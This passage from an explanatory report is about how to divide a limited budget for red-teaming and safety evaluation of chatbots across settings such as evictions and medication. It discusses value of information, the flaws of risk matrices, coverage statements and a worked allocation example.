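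A much simpler rule did nearly as well, reaching 82% with 50 trials. It multiplied each scenario's observed failure rate by its impact score and picked the scenario with the highest result, except in one trial in ten, when it picked a scenario at random. A small charity could follow this rule with a spreadsheet.

These results don't show that adaptive allocation finds more kinds of failure. The total goes up each time a scenario fails, so a program can score well by running one faulty payment scenario repeatedly. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures don't necessarily mean more varied ones.

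The impact scores would also be dangerous to use outside an airline. A request for information gets the lowest score, which is reasonable for a question about flight times, but in medicine or benefits advice the information itself can cause harm. An organiser who copied these scores would direct testing away from the questions that a pharmacist or welfare adviser should ask.

A setting may still be unsafe when the program stops testing it. A question that gets a bad answer one time in 20 has a 77% chance of getting no bad answers in five tests. To find such failures, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses results from similar questions to rank those with the same early results and decide which to test again.

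*RedTWIZ* (2025) used adaptive allocation to choose among attack strategies in a live competition with a limited number of attempts. The method could also work for choosing among domains but, as with automated attackers, only among those already on the list.

### Which tests could change a decision

A test is worth running only if its result could change what somebody does. Economists call the expected benefit of better decisions the value of information.

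Suppose a council is deciding whether to let a chatbot answer questions about eviction. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot has a serious fault, which would do $1 million of harm. Blocking the chatbot from the subject would cost tenants $200,000 in lost help. Without a test, the expected harm from allowing it is $300,000, so the council should block it and accept the $200,000 loss. With a perfect test, the council would block it only if the test found the fault, and the expected loss would fall to 30% of $200,000, or $60,000. The test is therefore worth up to $140,000.

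If the chance of a fault were 90%, the same test would be worth only $20,000, because the council would almost certainly say no anyway. The most valuable tests are therefore often in settings where the decision is uncertain, even if failures are more likely elsewhere. By this measure, a test has no value to a developer that will release its model whatever the testers find, although the results may still help users and regulators.

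Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix. They score each danger from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, then multiply the two scores. This is quick and easy to explain, and it can help a team shorten a long list of dangers. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury score severity in a similar way, but replace the likelihood score with test results.

A risk matrix that multiplies likelihood and severity ranks can put dangers in the wrong order. Suppose each step up in likelihood means three times as likely and each step up in severity means ten times as bad. A danger with likelihood 2 and severity 5 has about 11 times the expected harm of one with likelihood 4 and severity 3, but it scores 10 and the other scores 12. A matrix also requires a likelihood score for settings that nobody has tested, and it leaves out the cost of a test.

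### Publishing what a test left out

Readers can't judge a test's coverage unless they know what it left out. Gaikwad proposes that every new benchmark come with a coverage statement listing the languages, legal systems and settings it does and does not represent. Red-teamers could include one in their reports too. For a test of benefits advice, they might write that two advisers tested 200 single-message questions in English about food stamps in three states, and that nobody tested questions from immigrants, longer conversations or other languages.

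Some published work already contains parts of a coverage statement. Williams and colleagues list the kinds of traffic they excluded, and about a third of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed describe their blind spots. But people can easily overlook limits. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried their dashboard of safety scores, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent. A coverage statement should therefore appear next to the headline result.

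Organisers should also publish their severity weights. Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard has a slider that changes how much a model's ability counts towards its risk score. A model with a safety score of 80 and an ability score of 60 gets 80 if ability doesn't count, 57 if the two count equally, and 40 if only ability counts. A developer could similarly let readers change the weights for overdoses and evictions and see where the tests would go.

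### A procedure for dividing a budget

These methods can be combined. The example below uses invented numbers for an organiser with 600 hours of expert time.

1. **List the settings.** The organiser can start with usage data, complaints and incident reports, and with expert ratings such as those behind the divergence score for economic sectors. Welfare advisers, nurses and users can suggest settings that these sources miss.
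2. **Weight them.** For each setting, the organiser multiplies the share of people exposed by a severity weight. People who would suffer the harm should help choose the weights. The organiser should also try a second set, because a setting that gets plenty of tests under both is a safer choice than one that depends on a single disputed number.
3. **Reserve time for exploration.** The organiser sets aside 120 hours, or 20%. No formula gives the right share.
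4. **Run small expert pilots.** Experts run 20 tests in each setting, which takes 70 hours in this example.
5. **Reallocate.** The organiser uses the pilot results to divide the remaining 410 hours.

*Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluations should measure, recommends a similar two-step method for benchmarks, which estimates the standard deviations from a small first sample and then uses Neyman allocation for the rest. *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps updating the split as results arrive.

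| Setting | Share × severity | Hours per test | Pilot failures | Further tests | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 80% × 1 | 0.5 | 1 of 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Evictions | 15% × 20 | 1 | 5 of 20 | 245 | 245 |
| Medication | 5% × 50 | 2 | 0 of 20 | 68 | 135 |

The medication pilot shows why organisers shouldn't put raw pilot results into the formula. It found no failures in 20 tests, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and medication would get no further tests. Yet by the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as 15%. The figures in the table avoid this problem by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each pilot. If the 68 further medication tests also found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 3.4%.

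The organiser should give the exploration hours to people whose backgrounds differ from those of the pilot testers, and let them choose their own questions. A midwife might discover that women ask the chatbot whether bleeding in pregnancy can wait until Monday. The organiser would then add this question to the list, give it a weight and run a pilot. The organiser should reserve more than 20% of the next round for exploration if most of these testers' findings are new, and can reserve less if most are already on the list.
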